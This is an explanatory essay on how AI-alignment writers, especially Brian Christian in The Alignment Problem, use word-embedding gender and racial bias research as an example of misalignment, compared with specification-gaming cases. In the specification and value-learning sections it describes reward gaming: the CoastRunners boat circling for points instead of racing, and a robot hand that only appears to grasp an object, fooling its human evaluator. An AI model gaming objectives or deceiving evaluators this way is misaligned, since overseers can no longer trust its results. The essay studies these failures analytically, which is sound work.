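# Word-embedding bias as an example in writing about AI alignment

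## What is embedding bias, and what do alignment writers mean by specification and value learning?

Embedding bias is a social stereotype that researchers can measure in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. Two teams documented gender and racial bias in embeddings in 2016 and 2017. Over the next few years, several writers on AI alignment, the field that works on making AI systems do what people want, cited the finding as an example of a system learning something its makers never asked for. Whether it is a good example depends on what the two teams measured and on what alignment writers mean by several terms, including "alignment".

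### How a word embedding works

Software has to store words as numbers. The simplest way is to give each word an arbitrary index, but then the numbers don't show that "France" has more in common with "Italy" than with "teaspoon". A word embedding replaces the index with a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers, and words that people use in similar ways get similar vectors.

The best-known method for producing such vectors is word2vec, which Google researchers introduced in 2013. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) describes two versions. In one, the program averages the vectors of the four words before a gap and the four words after it, then guesses the missing word. In the other, skip-gram, it takes a single word and guesses its neighbours, up to ten on either side. As it works through a very large body of text, the program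 corrects each wrong guess by adjusting the vectors slightly to make the right answer more likely. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) sped the process up, partly by skipping many occurrences of very common words. The program is trained only to guess well, and nobody gives it definitions. "Nurse" ends up near "physician" because the two words appear near similar words.

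The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(\vec{u},\vec{v})=\frac{\vec{u}\cdot\vec{v}}{\|\vec{u}\|\,\|\vec{v}\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors equals 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths do not affect it.

Analogy arithmetic uses the differences between vectors. Suppose an embedding had only two coordinates, one for royalty and one for gender, with man at (0, 1), woman at (0, −1) and king at (1, 1). Then king − man + woman is (1, −1), where queen should be. Real embeddings have hundreds of unlabeled coordinates, but something similar happens in them. Mikolov and colleagues, citing earlier work, gave queen as the word nearest to king − man + woman. The program calculates the sum and then finds the word whose vector has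 the highest cosine similarity to the result. It excludes the three words in the question from the search, which matters for some of the famous examples.

The trick works less often than the famous queen example suggests. The Google team wrote 8,869 questions about meaning, such as capital cities and family relations, and 10,675 about grammar. In a comparison of methods trained on the same 320 million words, skip-gram correctly answered 55 per cent of the meaning questions and 59 per cent of the grammar questions, though even synonyms counted as mistakes.

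### What the two teams found

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, looked for gender associations in a pretrained word2vec embedding of Google News. They subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" to get a direction. A word's position along this direction roughly measures how female or male its associations are. Among occupations, homemaker, nurse and receptionist lay furthest towards "she", and maestro, skipper and protege furthest towards "he".

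To test whether those positions match stereotypes that people recognise, ten crowd workers in the United States rated each occupation. Their ranking agreed moderately with the embedding's, with a rank correlation of 0.51 (1 would mean identical order). A second embedding, trained on web pages with a different algorithm called GloVe, ordered the occupations much like the first, with a correlation of 0.81, so the pattern was not specific to one newspaper archive or one algorithm.

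Simply counting phrases would have missed the association between "nurse" and women, or reversed it. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent in print than "female nurse", presumably because writers leave the expected case unsaid. An embedding sometimes avoids this error because it draws on all the other words that surround "nurse", which resemble those that surround words for women.

The homemaker analogy in the paper's title became the emblem of the whole subject, but Bolukbasi and colleagues also ran a more systematic test. They gave the program only "she" and "he" and had it search for pairs of words, x and y, that differ in the same direction:

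$$S(x,y)=\cos(\vec{she}-\vec{he},\;\vec{x}-\vec{y})\quad\text{if }\|\vec{x}-\vec{y}\|\le 1,\ \text{otherwise } 0$$

The cut-off excludes pairs of words too far apart in meaning to make a sensible analogy. Ten crowd workers then judged whether each of 150 analogies made sense and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. At least five of the ten rated 72 analogies gender-appropriate (queen–king, sister–brother, ovarian cancer–prostate cancer). At least five saw a stereotype in 29, or about one in five, including nurse–surgeon, sewing–carpentry and cupcakes–pizzas. The search was designed to find gendered pairs. The share of stereotypes is enough to worry anyone who builds products on the embedding, but much smaller than a reader who knew only the paper's title would guess. The paper also proposed debiasing methods, which remove the gender component from words that ought to be neutral.

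In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) tested whether an embedding reproduces associations that psychologists had already found in people. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair concepts. People who associate flowers with pleasantness respond faster when "flower" is paired with "pleasant" than when "insect" is. The researchers replaced reaction time with cosine similarity and called the result the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT).

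WEAT needs two sets of target words, X and Y, say flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, say pleasant and unpleasant words. For any single word w, the first step is to find how much nearer it lies to A than to B:

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\vec{w},\vec{a})-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\vec{w},\vec{b})$$

The test statistic adds up these scores over X and subtracts their sum over Y. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers redivide the target words into two equal sets in every possible way and ask how often the gap comes out larger than the real one. The effect size is

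$$d=\frac{\bar{s}_X-\bar{s}_Y}{\mathrm{SD}}$$

Here $\bar{s}_X$ and $\bar{s}_Y$ are the average scores of the two sets of target words, and SD is the standard deviation, or spread, of the scores across both sets together. Because a wider gap between the sets also increases that spread, d cannot exceed 2.

For the main experiments Caliskan and colleagues used a GloVe embedding of 840 billion words of web text, and in a supplement they repeated everything with the Google News word2vec embedding. Six of their ten tests came out like this:

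| Target words | Attribute words | People | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| European American / African American names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Male / female names | Career / family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics / arts | Male / female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science / arts | Male / female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
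| Young / old people's names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

The numbers in the human column describe variation in people's response times, while those in the other two describe variation among words, so the authors warn against comparing their sizes directly. The third row therefore doesn't show that the embedding is more than twice as sexist as people. The direction of the effect is mostly the same across the columns. All ten tests on GloVe went the same way as the human results, and so did nine of the ten on word2vec. The exception was the test using names of the young and the old. The race result was also much smaller on word2vec, and the authors attribute the noisier results there to a smaller body of text, in which many of the names are rare.

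The word lists are also short. The career test uses eight male names, eight female names and eight words for each attribute. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) criticises studies of this kind for using short lists and for seldom including neutral control words, which would show how large a difference appears between sets of words with no associated stereotype. This criticism casts more doubt on the precise effect sizes than on whether the associations exist, because they recur across two embeddings and, for gender, in separate work by Bolukbasi and colleagues.

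Caliskan and colleagues also tested names from a well-known hiring experiment, in which economists had answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 otherwise identical résumés. Applicants with European American names were 50 per cent more likely to be offered an interview. In the GloVe embedding, those names were closer to pleasant words than the African American names were, with effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 for two different lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. This shows that the two groups of names appear among different words in print, which is consistent with the idea that such associations sway recruiters, but the evidence is circumstantial and can't establish it.

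Caliskan and colleagues also compared embedding associations with real statistics. They scored how strongly the vectors for 50 occupations leaned towards female words, and compared the scores with the percentage of women in those jobs in the United States in 2015. The correlation was 0.90. For 50 names used by both men and women, the same comparison with the 1990 census gave 0.84. An embedding that places "nurse" near "woman" therefore reflects fairly accurately, among other things, who works as a nurse, but the same association could do real damage in software that screens job applicants. They accordingly use "bias" in the neutral sense common in machine learning, to mean prior information, and reserve "stereotyped" for biases that derive from aspects of culture known to lead to harmful behaviour.

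### Two kinds of harm

Much of the vocabulary that fairness researchers use to describe that damage goes back to *The Trouble with Bias*, a keynote that AI Now Institute cofounder Kate Crawford gave at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2017. An allocative harm, as Gizmodo reported Crawford's definition, arises when a system grants or withholds an opportunity or resource, such as a mortgage. A representational harm arises when a system portrays members of a group in a way that reinforces the group's subordination, whether or not anyone is denied a loan as a result. Crawford had also set out the distinction that year in a paper with Solon Barocas, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach.

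Packt Hub's notes on the keynote describe allocation harms as immediate and easy to quantify, and representation harms as diffuse, slow and hard to formalise. The notes list the 2016 embedding paper as a case of stereotyping.

That seems the right place for it, because an embedding on its own allocates nothing. It can still feed a system that does. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagined a search for computer science doctoral students at one university, where the students' web pages are identical except for their names. Since the embedding puts computing terms nearer to "John" than to "Mary", a search engine that relied on it would rank John's page higher. The example is hypothetical. A real one, of a representational kind, comes from Caliskan and colleagues, who gave Google Translate two Turkish sentences with a pronoun that has no gender. It returned "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." (The translation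 system was a separate piece of software, so this shows the same stereotype in another product and does not trace it to an embedding.)

### Alignment, broad and narrow

Carroll (2018) surveyed the field in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* and found that alignment has no single accepted definition. In the broad sense, it concerns behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes the problem as how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions, which Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) call behaviour alignment in *Alignment of Language Agents*. In this sense, a system that does something its users did not want has an alignment problem, whatever the cause.

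The narrow sense concerns what the system is trying to do. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI aligned with a person H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Suppose an assistant goes out to buy apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned, because its motive was right and only its information was wrong. Someone using the broad sense would say that its behaviour was not what H wanted. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano called the narrow sense "intent alignment". His stereotypical bad case was an AI that wants a future full of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. Such an AI has a misaligned goal, meaning one that differs from what its designers or users want.

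Word embeddings fit the broad sense much better than the narrow one. An embedding is a table of numbers, so it is hard to see what it could be trying to do. Christiano concedes that it becomes hard to talk about alignment at all for systems of very low capability. Kenton and colleagues were unsure whether to ascribe intent even to the far more capable language models of 2021.

Both definitions depend on "what people want", and people want different things. Kenton and colleagues point out that "people" could mean one user, a company, a country or all of humanity, and that "want" could cover instructions, revealed preferences, well-being or the values of a society. These differences matter in practice for embeddings, because a historian of prejudice wants the stereotypes left in, while an employer who screens applicants should want them removed.

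### Specification and the boat that would not race

In writing about alignment, the specification is whatever designers supply to convey what they want to a machine. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, the obvious part of the specification is the rule that gives out the reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) also counts the environment in which the program trains. Kenton and colleagues add training data, and they list biases in text from the web among the things that can make data misspecified.

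*Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a guide from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes between the task the designer wants done, the stand-in objective the designer gives the system, and what the system then does. Misspecification is a gap between the task and the objective, which the designer may notice only in the system's behaviour.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the standard illustration of a specification problem, a program trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say that the point of the game is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the others. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would be a good enough measure of racing.

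The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It never finished the race. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

This is reward gaming, in which a system does well on its objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced small test environments for this and other safety problems. Krakovna and colleagues, who call it specification gaming, stress that the learning algorithm was not at fault. It worked as such an algorithm should, and a weaker one might never have found the lagoon. They collected around 60 examples of such behaviour. The boat has stayed in use as a teaching case longer than most of them, and Broadview Press'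 *Case Study* (2025) still sets it for students.

A system can learn the wrong goal even when it trains on a correct specification. DeepMind (2022) calls this goal misgeneralisation. The learned goal differs from the intended one in new situations, where the system competently pursues the wrong goal. So we can't tell from a bad result alone whether the fault lay in the objective, the data or what the system learned from them.

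### Value learning

Value learning is the attempt to have a machine infer what people value from their behaviour, judgements or writing, because writing down what people want is so error-prone. For the boat, OpenAI suggested having the program imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to complete the course, or having people rate its attempts. If people rate the attempts, a separate model learns to predict the ratings, and the program trains on those predictions instead of the game's score. This helps because people can often recognise a good result even when they could not have defined one in advance.

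The learned objective can also be wrong. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object, with a human evaluator judging its attempts on camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it seemed to be holding it. Training reinforced this behavior because the evaluator's approval was imperfect evidence of what the evaluator wanted.

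Writing is the most plentiful evidence of what people think, and an embedding is one of the simplest things a machine can learn from it. In the GloVe embedding, flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words, and European American names were closer than African American names. The same calculation on the same text produced both associations. Most people would endorse the first as a preference and reject the second, but the calculation does not distinguish between them.

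## How does Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem use the example?

Most general readers who know embedding bias as an example of misalignment probably learned of it from Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020). Polhemus (2020) reports in *Brown CS Alum Brian Christian's Third Book Addresses Machine Learning* that Christian, who studied computer science and philosophy, spent four years on the book and interviewed about a hundred machine-learning researchers. The New York Times later listed it among the five best books about artificial intelligence. After a prologue on the invention of the neural network in the 1940s, the introduction begins with word2vec, so the "doctor" and "nurse" example is the first one readers see of machine learning going wrong.

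### Three stories before the definition

Christian starts with word2vec, which Google released in 2013, and the excitement over its analogies. SuperSummary's study guide to the book gives one example, that Beijing is to China as Moscow is to Russia. In 2015, Tolga Bolukbasi and Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the homemaker paper, tried "doctor − man + woman" and got "nurse". The Kirkus review mentions another result from the book's opening, "shopkeeper − man + woman", which gave "housewife".

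The story supports the fairly modest claim that success at a technical task doesn't guarantee that people will like everything the system has learned. Word2vec succeeded at its task, but it learned the stereotype from the same training that it learned about capital cities from. The claim does not depend on the word "nurse", since Bolukbasi and colleagues found other stereotypes when they searched systematically.

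The second story is about COMPAS, a program by the company Northpointe that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. American courts use such scores when deciding on bail and parole. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS scores in Florida and reported racial bias. Christian returns to the dispute in the second chapter, in a passage that SuperSummary quotes. COMPAS was right 61 per cent of the time for Black and white defendants alike, but Black defendants were twice as likely to be rated higher-risk and then not reoffend, while white defendants were twice as likely to be rated lower-risk and then face new charges.

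COMPAS has more serious consequences than the word-embedding example, because its scores can affect whether someone goes free, whereas "nurse" was only an answer on a screen. COMPAS also illustrates that a system can be fair by one statistical measure and unfair by another, so its designers have to decide which kind of fairness they want before they can check whether the system provides it.

Christian's next story is about the CoastRunners boat, which circled a lagoon while Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, watched. The fault lay in the rule that awarded points, and the boat had learned nothing about people. According to *The Alignment Problem, by Brian Christian*, a detailed summary of the book on Pedro Doria's wiki, Christian then explains the three main branches of machine learning. Unsupervised learning finds structure in unlabelled data, as word2vec does. Supervised learning generalises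 from labelled examples, such as past defendants who did or did not reoffend. Reinforcement learning pursues rewards, as the boat did. The three stories match the three branches neatly, so Christian had a good teaching reason to choose them, whether or not they are failures of the same kind.

### What Christian calls the alignment problem

Christian names the alignment problem only after this, on pages 12 and 13. In the passage, which SuperSummary quotes, he compares people who build machine-learning systems to the sorcerer's apprentice, who gives a tireless force imprecise instructions and then scrambles to stop it. He describes the problem as how to get such systems to learn people's norms and values, grasp what people intend and, most importantly, "do what we want".

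This is alignment in the broad sense, which can cover an embedding. But the comparison to the apprentice fits the boat much better than it fits word2vec, because nobody gave word2vec instructions about doctors or had to scramble to stop it. The phrase about norms fits awkwardly too. Word2vec had captured some of the norms of the people who wrote its training text rather well, but many of its users would prefer not to pass those norms on.

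Christian uses the term "alignment problem" more narrowly later in the book, judging by two passages copied into a reader's notes on its Hardcover page. On page 151 he restates the problem for reinforcement learning as how to arrange rewards to bring about the behaviour we want. On page 295 he credits the mathematician Norbert Wiener with its "first succinct expression". In 1960 Wiener warned about machines that people cannot effectively interfere with once they have started them, and wrote that we had better be sure of the purpose we put into them. An embedding collects no rewards and has no purpose of its own, and anyone can delete the file that contains it. Readers who apply the example on page 6 to the problem described on page 295 are therefore using one name for two rather different worries.

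Christian uses the term "alignment problem" even more broadly in *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), an interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers. He told Robert Wiblin that climate change and inequality were alignment problems too. In his account, a society picks a measure such as GDP per head, which tracks what people care about only up to a point, and then optimises it. Wiblin objected that everyone already knows profit and the public interest diverge on climate, and that the problem persists because some groups gain from it. Christian called the objection "totally fair".

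Wiblin's objection also applies to biased software. An employer may keep a biased screening tool because it is cheap, even after someone has explained exactly what is wrong with it. A better way of telling machines what we want would not help much in that case.

### Where the bias comes from

Christian returns to embeddings in the first chapter, "Representation", where his account is more careful. Much of the chapter is about pictures. Google Photos had labelled photographs of Black people "gorillas", and, as Pedro Doria's wiki summarises the argument, Christian thinks the phrase "racist algorithm" obscures the cause, which was the training examples rather than the general-purpose learning procedure. He compares training data to "Shirley cards", which the photographic industry used to calibrate colour film and which almost always showed white skin. He also describes Joy Buolamwini and Timnit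 Gebru's finding that commercial face-analysis systems did far worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

In these cases the data leave some people out entirely or almost entirely, and an obvious remedy is to add them. Buolamwini and Gebru, for example, built a more balanced set of faces for testing. This remedy doesn't work for word embeddings if the stereotype runs through written English as a whole, because collecting more writing brings in more of the stereotype. On pages 33 and 34, in another passage that SuperSummary quotes, Christian imagines a dataset close to the whole of written English, about a hundred billion words, and asks what to do if "it's the world itself that's biased".

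A sceptic might reply that it would be more useful to know which world Christian means, because "biased" can describe an unequal society or a prejudiced description of one. Embeddings pick up both. The link between "nurse" and women partly reflects who works as a nurse, but no employment statistic could make it accurate to associate African American names with unpleasant words. Christian's question covers both kinds of bias, though someone trying to repair an embedding might want to treat them differently.

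The chapter also gives a reason to care about bias in word embeddings. On page 30, according to the notes on Hardcover, Christian quotes an early warning by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum that computer systems are inexpensive to distribute, so if a biased system becomes a standard, its bias becomes pervasive. On page 49 he quotes Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of the WEAT paper, who thought it terrifying that models trained today might still be in use in 50 years. Both warnings apply to embeddings, which developers can download ready-made and build into their own products.

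### Repair, and reasons not to repair

If more text won't help, someone has to alter the embedding. The researchers at first thought this would be easy. In their own account, Social Media Collective's *Amplifying and neutralizing gender bias using machine learning algorithms* (2016), they promised that they could remove the gender associations between professions, names and sports "with a touch of a button". They knew that deleting people's names would not be enough. "Computer programmer" lies closer to "baseball" than to "gymnastics", so a program could still infer gender from an applicant's hobbies.

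Three years later, Kalai co-wrote *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (Swinger, Heffernan and colleagues, 2019), which presents an algorithm that lists an embedding's biases instead of testing for ones that researchers already suspect. The algorithm looks for geometric patterns that link people's names with ordinary words and phrases. It found many offensive associations in publicly available embeddings, including in one that had supposedly been debiased. This result supports Christian's theme better than the "nurse" analogy does, because it shows that people who remove the fault they have noticed may still be a long way from a system that does what they want.

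Some researchers also see reasons to keep the stereotypes. In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Silicon Valley's Sexist Algorithms* (2016), Narayanan warned that removing biases automatically could distort a computer's representation of the world, and suggested thinking of them "not as a bug but a feature". He argued that what counts as a terrible prejudice in one application may be exactly the meaning someone wants from the data in another. Social scientists and humanities scholars now use embeddings to measure stereotypes in collections of text, and a debiased embedding would hide what they are trying to measure.

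This use of the technology as a record of ourselves is close to Christian's own interests. He told Wiblin that his whole career has been about what computing teaches us about being human. His website describes the book as a hard look at our culture as well as our technology.

### Why Christian joined the two subjects

The 80,000 Hours interview is the best evidence of Christian's aims. He began working on the book full-time in the summer and autumn of 2016. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom had by then warned about long-term existential risk from AI, and in *Weapons of Math Destruction*, Cathy O'Neil was warning about the harms of algorithms already in use. Christian wanted to write about what people do after such warnings. He also wanted to teach readers how machine learning works, which he felt much of the public discussion left out.

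That summer was a good time to see AI safety and fairness as connected. ProPublica published its COMPAS investigation, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and several co-authors, turned rather abstract worries about AI into research problems that machine-learning specialists could start on. Christian told Wiblin that he had a hunch the safety agenda and the fairness agenda "were really part of the same project". In both, the aim is to make machine-learning systems do what we want, whether the system is a six-parameter formula that recommends parole or a language model with 100 billion parameters. About half the people he spoke to disagreed.

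Christian had the idea of a single project before he did most of the research, so the book's arrangement reflects a view he already held. By 2021 he thought that the view had aged well and that more people had moved towards it than away from it. He based this impression on conversations and offered no count.

Amodei had encouraged him early on, saying that the problems were closely related "even at a technical level". Christian's examples of technical work that safety researchers could begin on were transparency and robustness to distributional shift (coping with situations unlike those in the training data). Robustness has little to do with the embedding case, because the stereotype appears without any change from the training data. Transparency is more relevant. Researchers can use analogy arithmetic and WEAT to find out what a model has learned when its score on the training task shows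 no problem, and those who worry about more powerful systems need methods that do the same.

We learn less from the interview about why word2vec comes first, because Wiblin was short of time and began about a third of the way into the book, with reinforcement learning. In another interview, National Academies' *The Human Implications of AI with Brian Christian*, Christian talks about professionals who never trained to work with AI and suddenly have to, such as a judge given risk scores or a doctor given a new diagnostic model. He may have had such readers in mind. For them, a hiring search that ranks John above Mary is an easier introduction to the subject than an AI that escapes human control.

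### What he argues and what the order suggests

Christian argues that biased models and reward-gaming agents both fail to do what people want, and that the people working on them share a cause. On page 15 he gives two reasons for alarm: research is getting closer to general intelligence, and machine learning is reaching into ethically sensitive parts of life. He then describes a single "diverse group" gathering in response, the alignment problem's "first responders". This claim about a community and its purpose could be right even if debiasing an embedding and controlling a powerful agent needed entirely different methods.

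The order of the stories could easily lead a reader to the stronger conclusion that a program's sexist answer is an early symptom of catastrophe. Christian moves from that answer to a score that affects a defendant's liberty, then to a racing boat that doesn't race as intended, and a few pages later he is writing about "catastrophic divergence". Bayesian Investor's *The Alignment Problem* (2021), a review of the book, says that this organisation nudges readers to wonder whether today's mistakes are the tip of an iceberg.

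The embedding example can't support that conclusion, because word2vec trained on ten times as much text would still be a table of numbers. Only the boat example shows how greater ability can make a failure worse. The book's structure partly reflects this difference. Shah (2020), in a review also titled *The Alignment Problem*, lists gender bias among the current problems that open the book, and finds that only the last part directly addresses how to align AI systems with our often unknown objectives.

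That last part connects the two subjects better. On page 247, in a passage quoted on the website Hardcover, Christian discusses a 2004 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky wanted machines to follow what we would wish if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished we were, rather than simply imitate our norms "as we imperfectly embody them". A machine that learns its norms from human writing may learn the prejudices too, and this worry applies to a very capable system as much as to word2vec.

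The book leaves open whose wishes should count. Christian had planned a tenth chapter, and told Wiblin he was interested in how a system should deal with many users who want different things. But the book was already about 18 months overdue, and he ran out of time and space. Embedding bias would have suited that chapter well, because some users want it removed and others want to study it.

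## Which other alignment books, talks and research agendas used it from 2017 to 2021?

Few other alignment researchers used embedding bias as an example, and those who came closest did not name it. They usually used the CoastRunners boat to show a machine doing something its makers never intended.

Five research publications give a rough idea of how common the example was outside Christian's book. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sets out five research problems, and all four later publications cite it. It appeared in June 2016, a month before the homemaker paper, so it only shows where the field started. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the instructions people give machines with the contracts people make with each other. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) is a philosophical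 chapter covering topics from biased algorithms to superintelligence. Kenton and colleagues (2021) examine how language models can go wrong, and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) sets out a new research agenda.

| Use of embedding bias | Work | Social bias | Boat race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names it | Christian's *The Alignment Problem* | First story of the introduction, then part of the first chapter | Third story of the introduction |
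| Alludes to it | Kenton and colleagues | Bias in word representations; doctors as male | Under objective gaming |
| Alludes to it | Gabriel and Ghazavi | Jobs and gender stereotypes, without a citation | Under reward hacking |
| Only other algorithmic bias | Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield | Photo labels and hiring | First paragraph |
| No case of social bias | Amodei and colleagues | Fairness as a related topic | Not yet published |
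| No case of social bias | Hendrycks and colleagues | Fairness as a value and as a related field | Under proxy gaming |

None of the four later publications has the homemaker paper or the WEAT paper in its list of references. All four have the boat.

Six works are too few to show that only Christian used the example. The sample contains no recorded talks by alignment researchers, and it leaves out Stuart Russell's popular book *Human Compatible* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell's essay *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) and *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Because "doctor − man + woman" is short and surprising, it may well have been more common in lectures than in research papers. Kate Crawford's 2017 keynote used the embedding research, but the talk was about fairness.

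### Robots came first

Alignment research in these years was mostly about agents that act in the world, so word embeddings, which are tables of numbers, got little attention. Amodei and colleagues wanted to prevent accidents, which they defined as cases where a designer has a task in mind but the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected. Embedding bias arguably fits this definition. It also fits their classification, which separates accidents caused by a wrong objective from those that happen despite a right one, for instance because of "poorly curated training data". But they illustrated the fitting category with other examples, such as a robot that experiments with a wet mop in an electrical outlet, or one that cleans an office with the harsh materials it learned to use in a factory.

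The paper uses this imaginary robot as an example throughout. It presents such machines as more worrying than other software because people may be unable to correct a system that controls something directly, whereas systems that only make recommendations to people usually have limited potential to cause harm. On this view, a word embedding is among the least harmful kinds of software. A fairness researcher would reply that a recommendation about whom to hire or jail can do plenty of harm, and that people don't correct mistakes they haven't noticed.

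Discrimination appears near the end of the paper, in a list of related topics that also includes privacy and security. Amodei and colleagues write that work on these topics is often closely related to work on accidents or overlaps with it, and they expect a "fruitful intersection". They left others to make the connection, though Amodei later encouraged Christian in the same spirit.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, DeepMind's 2018 research agenda, does use an example from language software. Developers commonly judge machine translation by its BLEU score, which measures how closely the output matches human translations. The paper calls this a poor stand-in for real quality and notes that such measures produce degenerate results when a system optimises them directly. This is the same problem as in the boat example. The stereotyped pronouns that Caliskan and colleagues got from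 Google Translate illustrate a different problem, because a translation system can produce them without exploiting any loophole in its score.

The same paper sets aside what it calls the "preference payload": whose preferences an agent should follow, and how to trade off the preferences of different users. It considers one agent with one user. Anyone who makes that simplification has less use for embedding bias, since the people whom a biased search engine harms are mostly not the ones searching. (A third DeepMind text from the period, Ortega and Maini's 2018 overview of AI safety, took its examples from video games and gridworlds, according to Kenton and colleagues.)

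### Bias as a gap in the contract

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, claimed most directly that bias is part of the alignment problem. Their paper opens with the example of the boat.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward function to a contract. Lawyers and economists have known for decades that contracts are nearly always incomplete, because people can't foresee everything, can't afford to write it all down, or can't describe it in terms a court could check. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons, so they regard misspecification as routine and largely unavoidable, even for competent designers.

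They define an AI as misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the relevant humans, who include anyone its behaviour affects. This wide definition helps explain why they write that fairness and bias in machine learning "are fundamentally alignment problems". They support the claim in one sentence, writing that fairness researchers try to align algorithms' decisions with complex human goals, such as choosing between job applicants on ability but not gender or race. The claim comes in the middle of a list that also includes off switches and the difficulty of combining many people's preferences.

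They cite five papers on fair algorithms there, none of them about word embeddings. One, *Learning Fair Representations*, is about representations of people's records. They had in mind bias in an algorithm's decisions about people, where someone can compare the results for different groups. An embedding makes no decisions and has no reward function, so their definition applies to it only if read loosely.

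Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give their examples of bias later, in a discussion of property rights. Economists have found that when a contract can't cover everything, it can be best to give ownership to whoever makes the most important decisions it leaves open. The owner keeps the profits and so has a reason to care about everything that affects them. Designers could reward a machine on the same principle. A system that labels photographs for a social network might gain reward as the network grew, sold more advertising or kept more of its employees, and lose reward for bad publicity. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that Google probably suffered on all of these measures when its software labelled Black people as gorillas. They also suggest that a fair hiring algorithm would need far more information about how people judge hiring decisions.

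The proposal works only if the harm also affects the system's owner. Google suffered from the photo labels because people saw them and complained. If a search engine ranks John's page above Mary's, its owner may not suffer at all, because Mary doesn't know it happened. The embedding example would therefore have been a harder test of the proposal than the photo labels were.

The paper's main idea is more ambitious. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want machines that can predict which actions a community would condemn, and that count this as a reason against those actions. Human workers already do this when a contract is incomplete. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk round a vase in her way, even if her contract doesn't mention vases, because the community's rules fill the gap and she knows she would be blamed, and perhaps billed, for breaking it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield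 don't want designers to build in one community's values, because values vary too much and depend too heavily on context. If the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, for example, people may not care about the vase.

Embedding bias is a warning to anyone who wants to build such a machine from text. Word2vec learned which words people use together, including a link between nurses and women. That link doesn't show whether people would condemn a hospital for rejecting a male nurse.

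### "Social value misalignment"

Gabriel and Ghazavi begin their chapter with the idea that technologies can fix social values in place. One of their examples is the political theorist Langdon Winner's account of Robert Moses, whose low bridges in New York limited public transport from poorer, mostly non-white neighbourhoods to wealthier public spaces. They present algorithmic bias as the machine-learning version of this old problem.

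They write that language software learned to associate certain types of job with gender stereotypes, which led to "biased predictions that disadvantaged women". They also describe racial bias in parole and policing software, and face-analysis and healthcare systems that performed poorly for women and non-white people. They call these cases "social value misalignment" because the technology is out of line with values such as fairness, or with what society wants it to do.

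The sentence about jobs probably alludes to embedding bias, but it is hard to be sure because, unlike the other cases, it has no source. It also goes further than the embedding research did. Bolukbasi and colleagues' biased search engine was hypothetical, and Caliskan and colleagues' evidence about recruiters was circumstantial. Some other language software may have disadvantaged women as the chapter describes, but the evidence isn't in those two papers.

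Gabriel and Ghazavi use the boat later in the chapter, in a part on technical research, to illustrate reward hacking, another name for reward gaming. In between, they ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies. They answer that in many ways it doesn't, and cite algorithmic bias as evidence, although they add that such problems are often particularly acute in AI. They consider it new that AI systems have some autonomy and can arrive at solutions that surprise their designers. The chapter thus treats stereotyped software as a problem that AI shares with older technologies such as bridges, while the boat illustrates a problem that comes with autonomy.

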